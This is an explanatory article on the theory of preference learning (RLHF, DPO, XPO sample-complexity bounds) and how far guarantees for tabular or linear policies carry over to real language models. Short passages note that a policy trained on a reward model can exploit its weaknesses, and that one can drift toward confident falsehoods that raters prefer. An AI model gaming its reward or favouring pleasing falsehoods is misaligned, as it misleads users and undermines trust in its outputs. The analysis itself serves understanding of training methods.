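# Do tabular guarantees for preference learning say anything about real language models?

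## What does a guarantee about preference learning state?

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using people's judgments about which of its answers are better. The model takes a text prompt and produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Theorists therefore treat the model as a *policy*, $\pi(y|x)$, which gives the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preference learning starts from a *base model*, or reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has already learned from a large body of text and usually from examples of good answers.

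Many theoretical papers study this stage. Their theorems typically show that a method, given enough data, finds a policy close to the best possible one. Many of these theorems assume the policy is a table whose entries, one for every prompt and response, can be set independently. Others assume a simple linear structure. Real language models fit neither description exactly, so the wording of a guarantee matters a lot.

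### From comparisons to a policy

Preference learning uses comparisons between answers as its data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models' answers. When a user asked about the South African president, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer.

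To learn from such choices, one needs an assumption about how people make them. Most of the theory uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under this formula, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. The formula is older than language models, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from discrete choice theory. They assume that a person perceives each reward with independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks the response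 whose perceived reward is larger. Because the probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt has no observable effect.

The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. They then train the policy to produce responses that score well, while charging it for moving away from the base model. The quantity to maximize is the *KL-regularized objective*:

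$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the base model rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

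The penalty is there because the reward model is fitted to limited data. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy trained on the score alone can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the error depends on the training itself, because optimization changes which responses the policy produces and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

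### The best policy, and the step that needs a table

For a known reward, the objective has an exact solution, and much of the theory rests on it. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the base model's probability times an exponential bonus for reward, with $Z(x)$ rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Substituting it into the objective and collecting terms gives, for any policy $\pi$,

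$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The "best" policy here is the one that best trades reward against closeness to the base model, so it can still favor a worse response. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses whose rewards differ by 1, and the base model gives the worse one probability 0.9 and the better one 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which raises its probability above 0.999. With $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies the odds by only 7.4, which raises the probability to 0.45, so the worse response is still more likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and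 RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the optimal policy keeps the base model's wrong ordering whenever the base model's log-odds in favor of the worse response exceed the reward difference divided by $\beta$.

The last step of the derivation assumes a *tabular policy*, which has as many parameters as there are prompt-response pairs. The divergence from $\pi^*$ can reach zero only if the policy can match $\pi^*$ at every response to every prompt, and in general only a policy whose probabilities are all free can do that for any reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore carries out the derivation for "a general non-parametric policy class". *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) makes the assumption explicit. A transformer (the kind of neural network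 behind current language models) has far fewer parameters than a tabular policy, and they are shared, so a change that raises the probability of one response generally changes the probabilities of many others. The identity above still holds for a transformer, but the policy can only come as close to $\pi^*$, on average over prompts, as its architecture allows, and the closed form no longer describes the result.

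Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed form into a training method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

The awkward term, $\log Z(x)$, would require a sum over all possible responses. It is the same for every response to a prompt, though, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of each human choice through the optimal policy alone. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ by a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fitting it to the recorded choices, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, yields the DPO loss:

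$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\,-\,h_\theta(x,y_w)}\big)\Big].$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. It serves as a reward, and researchers call it the *implicit reward*. The loss falls as the winner's implicit reward increases relative to the loser's. Developers can train the model with a classification-style loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarization.

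They also proved that if the base model gives every response some probability, each reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The policy can again be any assignment of probabilities. A network with limited parameters can express only some implicit rewards, and if the true reward is not among them, DPO and two-stage RLHF can give different results. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that the two methods agree when the reward models and the policies cover the same set of rewards and the family of policies contains the relevant optima.

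### A theorem taken apart

The closed form describes the target. It does not tell anyone how much data it takes to get there, and most guarantees are about that. A good specimen comes from Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. Their method, XPO, gathers comparisons during training. In each of $T$ rounds it draws a prompt, samples one response from the current policy and one from the base model, obtains a preference label, and refits the policy with the DPO loss plus a term that pushes it toward unfamiliar responses. Their main theorem, under conditions discussed below, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the final policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

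$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

The left side is the shortfall from the optimum. It equals $\beta$ times the average divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\pi^*$, by the identity in the previous section. At $\beta = 0.1$, a shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to an average divergence of 0.1.

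**The assumed class.** $\Pi$ is the family of policies that the method searches. It may be a table, a set of *linear softmax policies*, whose log-probabilities differ from the base model's by a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, up to a normalizing term, or a general family, such as all settings of the weights in a given network. Theorists call it *function approximation* when shared parameters replace the table. The choice of family determines which measure of size appears in the bound: the number of table entries, the dimension $d$, or, as here, the logarithm of the number of policies. For the linear case, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) quotes a requirement for XPO of order $d^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ reward queries, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall.

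Xie and colleagues assume **realizability**, meaning that $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$ exactly. An unrestricted table always meets this condition, and a linear softmax family meets it if the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. For any real network, the condition may or may not hold. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, think it often fails in practice, citing an influential early system that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. The theorem also assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. If either assumption is false, the problem is *misspecified*, and the bound as written no longer follows.

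**Coverage.** A learner can find only the good responses that appear in its data. The simplest measure of this is the *coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio, over all responses, of the target policy's probability to the base model's. Foster and colleagues informally interpret it as the number of samples one must draw from the base model before a high-reward response appears by chance. The XPO bound uses a less demanding measure, *coverability*, which replaces the base model with the single distribution that gives the best coverage. The theorem separately requires that no policy in the family depart too far from the base model on any response, and $V_{\max}$ measures how far.

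In this theorem, $T$ counts labelled comparisons. Setting the right side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ gives the *sample complexity*, which grows roughly as $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the permitted error requires about four times as much data. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) instead studies cumulative *regret*, the shortfall summed over all the policies used during learning, which includes performance lost along the way as well as the final result. Convergence theorems count optimization steps, often assuming unlimited data or a known reward. A fast rate for one of these quantities does not imply a fast rate for another. For example, an optimizer can converge in a few steps to the wrong policy if the data are too sparse.

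The **probability of failure**, $\delta$, is the chance that the guarantee fails because of which prompts, responses and labels happened to come up in training. It is not the rate at which the finished model misbehaves. The amount of data required grows only logarithmically in $1/\delta$, so lowering $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million at most roughly triples it.

**The hidden constants.** The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a fixed numerical factor, and the summary form of the sample complexity omits much more. Solving the full inequality for $T$ squares everything in front of the root, so the required $T$ contains a factor $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. That factor is about 55 for a range of 1 and about 485 million for a range of 5. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When one response's reward is 5 higher than another's, the lower-reward response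 wins fewer than one comparison in a hundred, and it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from labels that nearly always agree. Xie and colleagues noted in 2024 that every earlier sample-complexity guarantee in this framework had such an exponential term.

Bounds of this sort have a common form, which Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives as a template: the product of coverage, the complexity of the problem or model family, a power of the number of steps, $1/\varepsilon^2$, and $\log(1/\delta)$. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ corresponds to "probably" and $\varepsilon$ to "approximately". Steier offers the template as a reading aid, not a theorem. When a bound is too large to be useful, the template helps to locate the factor responsible.

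### What "provably efficient" means

The phrase appears in titles and abstracts throughout this literature, recently in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026). To an engineer it may suggest a method that has low costs. In theory it usually means that the cost grows no faster than a polynomial in certain named quantities. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) contains an explicit version for reinforcement learning on tables. An algorithm is "efficient PAC-MDP" if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both the number of poor decisions it makes and its computation per step stay below some polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and a measure of the planning horizon. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting step by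 step.)

"Some polynomial" leaves the exponent and the constants open, so a requirement of $10^{12}\,d^{6}/\varepsilon^{4}$ comparisons would qualify. For language models, it matters more which quantities the polynomial depends on. If an action is an entire response, the number of actions is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length, so a requirement polynomial in the number of actions is exponential in the length of the text. The XPO theorem avoids this because its bound is stated in terms of coverability and $\log|\Pi|$, which can be far smaller, though the theorem doesn't establish that they are small for a given model. The method still counts as efficient despite the exponential in $R_{\max}$, because the efficiency statement treats the reward range as a constant.

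An algorithm can also be efficient in data without being efficient in computation. The 2012 definition already has a weaker grade, plain "PAC-MDP", which drops the limit on computation. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) distinguishes three levels in theoretical reinforcement learning: few samples with arbitrary computation, few calls to a subroutine assumed to be available (an *oracle*), and low computation from end to end. XPO is proven to be efficient in data, but each round requires the exact minimizer of a training loss over the whole family. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this loss is non-convex even for linear softmax policies, so a search may settle at a point that is not the minimum. Gradient descent on a large network is a practical substitute for exact minimization, but there is no proof that it finds the minimum.

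Better proofs would not remove that gap entirely. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a reinforcement learning problem with a kind of linear structure that theorists had hoped would make learning easy. A polynomial number of queries is enough to solve it, but no efficient algorithm can do so unless NP = RP (in effect, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for a whole family of notoriously hard search problems). This result is for general reinforcement learning, without a base model to help. Foster and colleagues found a related gap in a setting much closer to language models, where they count reward queries separately from samples drawn from the model. For linear softmax policies, the number of reward queries can stay low even without good coverage by the base model. In their framework, however, any algorithm must in the worst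 case draw a number of samples at least on the order of the coverage coefficient or $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, whichever is smaller. A method that needs few human labels can therefore still need an infeasible amount of sampling.

### What "aligned" means in a theorem

Alignment ordinarily has a broad meaning. Zeng and colleagues describe it loosely as an assurance that a system produces what its user intends or prefers, without side effects such as deception or manipulation. A theorem about "alignment" with human preferences normally establishes something much narrower, that $J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon$. This means the learned policy's average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the base model, is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest attainable value. The reward is the one underlying the labels in the Bradley-Terry model, and the average is over the training distribution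 of prompts.

That inequality has no separate term for deception. The reward is whatever number accounts for the raters' choices. If raters tend to prefer a confident falsehood to an honest admission of doubt, the falsehood has the higher reward, and a policy that produces it more often comes closer to the optimum.

The average shortfall can also be small when a policy does badly on some prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy that matches the optimum on 99% of prompts and falls short by a full point on the remaining 1% has an average shortfall of 0.01. Most theorists would call that excellent, but users may disagree if the bad 1% are requests for medical advice. And the prompts that people send after release need not follow $\rho$. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) notes that real users' preferences can also differ from those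 in the training data, for example by region or demographic group. In a small test of changed prompts, Rafailov and colleagues trained a policy with DPO to summarize Reddit posts and then gave it news articles. GPT-4 judged its summaries better than the reference summaries about 61% of the time on Reddit and 36% on news. A guarantee stated for Reddit prompts would not have limited this drop, though the drop is not a clean measure of lost ability because the two sets of references differ in quality and style.

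Bradley-Terry with a single reward function treats all raters as one person with noisy judgment. Suppose that 70% of users like response A better than B by 1 unit, 30% like B better by 4 units, and each group chooses according to its own Bradley-Terry model. A then wins about 52% of all comparisons, so a single fitted reward ranks A slightly higher, although B is better by half a unit on average. The strength of the minority's preference barely affects the result, because each person contributes only one vote per comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method can, in general, recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Preferences may also be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no assignment of rewards fits them.

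In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the single rater implied by the fitted reward a "mythical" user. They measure the loss to the real population as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. For RLHF and DPO with a limit on how far the policy can move from the base model, the worst-case ratio grows exponentially with how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility, and it can be unbounded when the method of picking pairs for comparison introduces correlations. These are worst cases, not estimates for any deployed system. They arise even with unlimited comparisons and a policy free to take any distribution at each prompt, so a perfect table would not prevent them.

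## What do table-based bounds say at the scale of a language model?

Tabular policies are common in the theory of preference learning. Shi and colleagues begin their comparison of RLHF and DPO by surveying the field's assumptions. They classify the original derivation of DPO as tabular, for both rewards and policies, and a foundational 2023 analysis of RLHF as linear. They also list five theoretical papers and four proposals for DPO-style methods that assume realizability. A table satisfies that assumption automatically, but a paper can assume realizability without assuming a table, and the papers listed are only examples from the literature. Still, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, also describe tabular policies as common and name four earlier papers that use them.

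### How large the table is

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes responses of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) give about that vocabulary size for many current models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Each prompt then has $(10^5)^{200} = 10^{1000}$ possible responses, and a tabular policy has a separate parameter for each one. Even the two-token responses to a single prompt would need a table with ten billion entries.

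Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent described this problem in 2000 in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. They calculated that an unrestricted distribution over ten consecutive words from a 100,000-word vocabulary has $10^{50}-1$ free parameters.

A typical data bound for a table grows with the number of prompts times the number of responses, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. For one prompt and a permitted error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that comes to $10^{1002}$. If everyone alive compared two responses every second for a century, they would produce about $2.5\times10^{19}$ comparisons.

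Some published bounds are larger still. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove one for tabular reinforcement learning from preferences. When each episode consists of a single decision and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons in their bound is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\frac{S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states (prompts) and $A$ is the number of actions (responses). $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward differences into choice probabilities, about 0.2 for Bradley-Terry over this range. With one prompt and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives more than $10^{2003}$. Wang and colleagues describe tabular problems as ones whose state and action spaces are "finite and small", and they do not offer the formula as a bound for language models.

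Treating each token as a separate action doesn't help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the action as the next token and the state as the prompt plus everything written so far. This leaves only 100,000 actions, but there are about $10^{995}$ states by the time the model chooses its last token, so the number of state-action pairs is again about $10^{1000}$. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews an algorithm, PEPS, whose comparison bound grows with $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. With these numbers, $S^2A$ is about $10^{1995}$.

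Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and the base model assigns them almost no probability, so a better analysis could ignore them. But even if only two tokens were plausible at each step, there would be $2^{200}$ sensible responses, or about $1.6\times10^{60}$.

### What a table learns about the next prompt

An upper bound gives an amount of data that is enough, so an enormous bound might only mean that the analysis is loose. But tables have a deeper problem that no better analysis would remove.

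Suppose developers collect 60,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt, and use DPO to train a tabular policy that starts at the base model. According to the gradient formula that Rafailov and colleagues derive, each comparison moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. In a table, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_{x,y}}$, where $\theta_{x,y}$ is that entry's own parameter. The normalizing term is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

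$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) = \theta_{x,y_w} - \theta_{x,y_l}.$$

Only two parameters remain, so each comparison changes two entries, both for its own prompt, and the whole dataset changes at most 120,000. On a prompt outside the dataset, the policy is exactly the base model, even if that prompt differs from one in the dataset by a single comma. RLHF with a tabular reward model has the same problem, because no comparison gives any information about the rewards of responses to a new prompt.

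The table would also do badly on many of the prompts it was trained on. With one label per prompt, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, so fully minimizing it pushes the loser's probability toward zero relative to the winner's. If the better response's reward is higher by 1, Bradley-Terry raters choose the worse response 27% of the time. On those prompts, one noisy label would lead the table to give the better response almost no probability relative to the worse one.

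Unlike a tabular policy, a real language model can improve on prompts that were absent from its preference training. In one experiment by Shi, Zhou and Du, a language model went through three rounds of ordinary DPO on prompts from a safety dataset, Safe-RLHF. The reward model that had supplied the labels then scored its responses above the base model's on 77% of training prompts and 73% of test prompts. A tabular policy would score 50% on test prompts absent from training, because it would still be identical to the base model on them.

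Networks can generalize like this because their parameters are shared. Bengio and colleagues introduced shared word features into language modeling for this purpose. In their example, training a model on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also raise the probability it assigns to "A dog was running in a room", because the corresponding words play similar roles. They gave each word a short list of learned numbers and computed probabilities from those numbers, so that one sentence could inform predictions about many similar ones. Their main baseline was a smoothed trigram model, essentially a table of word probabilities given the previous two words. On a corpus of about a million words, the trigram model had a perplexity of 348 (roughly equivalent to choosing among 348 equally likely words). The network's perplexity was 265, or 258 when they combined it with the trigram model.

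Golowich and colleagues measured how far modern models are from being free tables. They arranged a model's log-probabilities, suitably centered, in a matrix with one row for each opening text and columns for possible continuations. In a free table, these entries could take any values. In the models they tested, a matrix of much lower rank approximated the entries well, so each row is close to a weighted sum of a limited number of patterns. This structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pretraining. The researchers could also produce coherent continuations of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. The approximation is not exact, and it describes a model's outputs as a whole, not the change that preference training makes to them. But it is direct evidence that a real model's probabilities for different prompts are closely related.

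A table is therefore a poor description of how preference training uses data. Whether a theorem about tables is still useful depends on which properties of the table its proof uses. Some theorems give exact formulas for the best policy, some bound how much data or how many training steps are enough, some show that a failure or drawback can occur, and some rank one method above another.

### Formulas for the best policy

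The formula for $\pi^*$ still describes the target for a language model. The identity behind it holds for any policy, so no architecture can score above $\beta\log Z(x)$ on a prompt. In the earlier two-response example, where the base model gives the better response a probability of 0.1, this ceiling is 0.77 when the rewards are 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$.

The further claim that training reaches the ceiling may be false. For example, suppose there are two equally common yes-or-no questions, with "yes" correct for the first and "no" for the second. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The base model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best tabular policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88 on both questions, for a score of 0.72. A model with a single parameter, which sets the probability of "yes" on both questions at once, can't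 match this. Raising the probability of the correct answer on one question lowers it equally on the other, so the model's best policy is the base model, which scores 0.5. A transformer is far more flexible and would easily separate two such questions. But it cannot separate every pair of prompts, and the formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't show which pairs it will fail to separate.

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) states that fitting a policy to a related formula, which gives the ideal policy after one training update, recovers that ideal policy if the policy family can represent it exactly and the normalizing term is known precisely. For a large network, the first condition is doubtful, and the second requires a sum over all responses.

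### Upper bounds on data and training steps

Bounds on data usually do not carry over, because their proofs rely on counting table entries, but the proof technique may still work with a different measure of size. Wang and colleagues prove their result for a general family of reward functions, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of times a learner can be surprised before it has learned the unknown function. For a table it is about $S \times A$, since each entry can be a new surprise. For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ fixed features, it is about $d$. With 4,000 features, the squared term falls from $10^{2000}$ to 16 million. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise gives a bound on human feedback that is polynomial in the number of features and depends on the complexity of the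 reward function, not on how the environment behaves.

A table is a special case of the linear model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) writes it as a linear policy with one feature per prompt-response pair, where each feature equals 1 for its own pair and 0 for all others. A bound in terms of the dimension $d$ therefore covers everything from a handful of features to a full table, and knowing that the bound is polynomial in $d$ doesn't tell us where a language model lies in that range.

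The smaller bounds also assume that 4,000 features can represent the reward people actually have. They may not be able to, whereas a table can represent any reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this kind of restriction in reinforcement learning with known rewards and no human comparisons. For restricted families, its bound has one term for errors due to limited data and another for the error of the best available fit. More data shrinks only the first term. The bound also multiplies the second by a measure of how differently the training data and the best policy are distributed over states, so a small average misfit can still allow a large loss.

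Some table bounds don't grow with the table. Agarwal and colleagues also analyze natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each update to suit the current policy. On a table with a single decision per episode, it comes within 0.01 of the best reward in 200 steps, whether there are three possible responses or $10^{1000}$. But the result assumes exact gradients, and the number of steps stays small because each step can adjust every entry in the table, which takes more work as the table grows. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function* likewise calls its own ideal update "computationally infeasible in large action spaces".

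### Counterexamples and lower bounds

A small table can be enough to refute the claim that a method always works, because one counterexample is sufficient. Suppose a paper shows that a method fails on a table with one prompt and three responses. A language model may well be given a prompt with three plausible answers and be able to set their probabilities almost independently. If so, nobody can claim that the method always works on language models.

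The example does not show how often the failure happens, because it may need particular rewards, a particular base model or an unusual way of choosing pairs, all chosen to make the method fail. Shared parameters can also change the outcome, since data from other prompts may correct the error or spread it. To find out how often the failure happens, one has to measure how often the example's conditions hold in real preference data and test whether real training fails when they do.

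A lower bound on data states that any method must use at least a certain number of queries in the worst case. Suppose one of $N$ responses to a prompt has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and a learner can query the reward of one response at a time. With no other information, the learner must test about $N/2$ responses on average to find the good one, because each query reveals nothing about which of the untested responses is good. This is infeasible when $N = 10^{1000}$. But if the rewards are a weighted sum of ten known features, ten well-chosen queries without noise determine the weights and therefore every reward. The lower bound for tables doesn't apply to this learner, because it assumes that any of the $N$ responses could be the good one.

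A worst-case lower bound for one collection of problems also holds for any larger collection that includes it, but not necessarily for a smaller one. Tables are the largest collection, so their lower bounds are the least likely to apply to a structured model. A lower bound for linear softmax policies, such as Foster and colleagues' bound on sampling, is more informative because it extends to any richer family that contains those policies, though it still describes only the worst case.

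### Rankings of methods

Theorems that rank methods are the least safe to apply to language models. Even in the tabular setting, proving that one method is better than another requires an upper bound on its error and a lower bound on the other's. When a paper compares two upper bounds, the worse bound may reflect a looser analysis rather than a worse method.

The ranking of RLHF and DPO can also change with the model family. The two methods tie when the reward and policy families both contain the right answers, as tables do. Shi and colleagues analyze the other cases, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. If only the policy family is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and strictly better in some problems. If only the reward family is too small, DPO has that advantage instead. If both are too small, either method can do better. They found the same pattern in small experiments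 with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, where they restricted the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last part. A tie on a table is therefore no evidence that the methods tie in a particular real system, where the policy family, the reward family, or both may be too small.

### Why theorists use tables anyway

If a method fails on a table even with unlimited data, the cause must be the objective, the preference model, the choice of comparisons or the optimizer, rather than too small a network or too little data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's result about populations with different preferences is an example of such a failure.

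Tables also make exact calculation possible. Shi, Zhou and Du studied how the choice of pairs affects the speed of DPO training. Most earlier theory assumed that a learner could find the exact minimum of the loss at each round, which hides the effect of gradient descent. With a table, they could follow the error from one gradient step to the next. They gave up one realistic feature of training to study another, which seems reasonable for a question about optimization. Theory for richer models can be much harder. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies linear softmax policies and notes that even their optimization is not well understood, so it also assumes exact gradients and a single prompt. It lists the linear policies and both assumptions as limitations.

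The most practical argument for tabular results is that they have suggested methods that researchers could then test. Shi, Zhou and Du proved that, in the tabular setting, DPO converges much faster if some of the pairs contrast a response with a high implicit reward and one with a low implicit reward. They then changed the method substantially to use it on language models. They replaced uniform sampling, which would mostly produce gibberish, with sampling from the current policy, and approximated the contrasting distributions by combining the token scores of the current and base models.

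After three rounds on Safe-RLHF, the resulting model beat the base model on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for DPO with both responses drawn from the current policy. On a second dataset the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The reward model that labeled the training pairs also judged the results, and the authors did not have the resources to run standard benchmarks. So the tabular analysis led to a method that probably helps somewhat, at least as scored by the reward model used in training. The experiments do not establish that it helps for the reason given in the proof, and Shi, Zhou and Du list the tabular assumption as a limitation.

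Clay and colleagues got some of the same control without a table. They trained real networks, with up to 8 billion parameters, on tasks as simple as producing one exact film quotation. Because there is a single target, they could measure its probability precisely, raise or lower it in the base model beforehand, and then change the reward or the prompts separately. They argue that this permits an analysis "that would be impossible in full-scale LLM post-training". Theorists make much the same argument for tables. The findings come from a few models and tasks and are not proved, but the networks have shared parameters, like the systems people use.

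## Can a language model be treated as linear in fixed features?

The simplest alternative to a table is a linear model, and much of the theory that goes beyond tables assumes one. Each prompt-response pair has a list of $d$ numbers, its *feature vector* $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x,y) = \langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Training changes the weights $\theta$ but not the features. One comparison can therefore change the predicted reward of many other responses, including responses to prompts outside the dataset.

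A transformer as a whole is not linear in its parameters. But the linearity assumption might hold for the last layer of a reward model, or for a whole network whose parameters barely change during training.

### A trained layer on top of frozen features

A reward model's score usually comes from a new output layer, called the *head*. The lower layers turn the prompt and response into a vector of a few thousand numbers, and the head takes a weighted sum of them. If developers freeze the lower layers and train only the head, the reward model is linear in fixed features. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use this design to protect the data of people whose conversations are used for training. They describe it as a widely used way to limit overfitting and unstable training. They also note that normalization layers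 in modern transformers keep the length of the feature vectors stable, and the theorems need a limit on that length.

Freezing the features makes the model linear in them but doesn't guarantee realizability, because people's true reward may depend on something the features don't capture. For example, if the features capture a response's length and politeness but carry no information about whether its citations are real, no choice of weights can penalize invented citations.

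Developers don't always freeze the features, either. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) holds the features fixed to simplify the analysis, but notes that training could change them too in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following system.

Even if the reward is exactly linear, the language model may be unable to represent the best policy, $\pi^*$. This policy is proportional to the base model's probability times $e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$. It is a linear softmax policy over whole responses, whereas the language model generates one token at a time using its own parameters. Cho and Sun's language-model method avoids the problem by not training the policy. It draws several responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score.

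### A network that barely moves

The linear approximation of a whole network comes from calculus. Let $w$ stand for all of the model's parameters and $w_0$ for their values in the base model. For a small change in the parameters,

$$\log\pi_w(y|x)\;\approx\;\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\big\langle\nabla_w\log\pi_{w_0}(y|x),\;w-w_0\big\rangle.$$

The gradient on the right has one entry per parameter, the rate at which the response's log-probability changes with that parameter. It depends only on the base model, so it stays fixed during training and can serve as $\phi(x,y)$. Under this approximation, the policy is a linear softmax policy once its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, and DPO's implicit reward is linear in $w-w_0$, which is useful for comparing DPO with RLHF.

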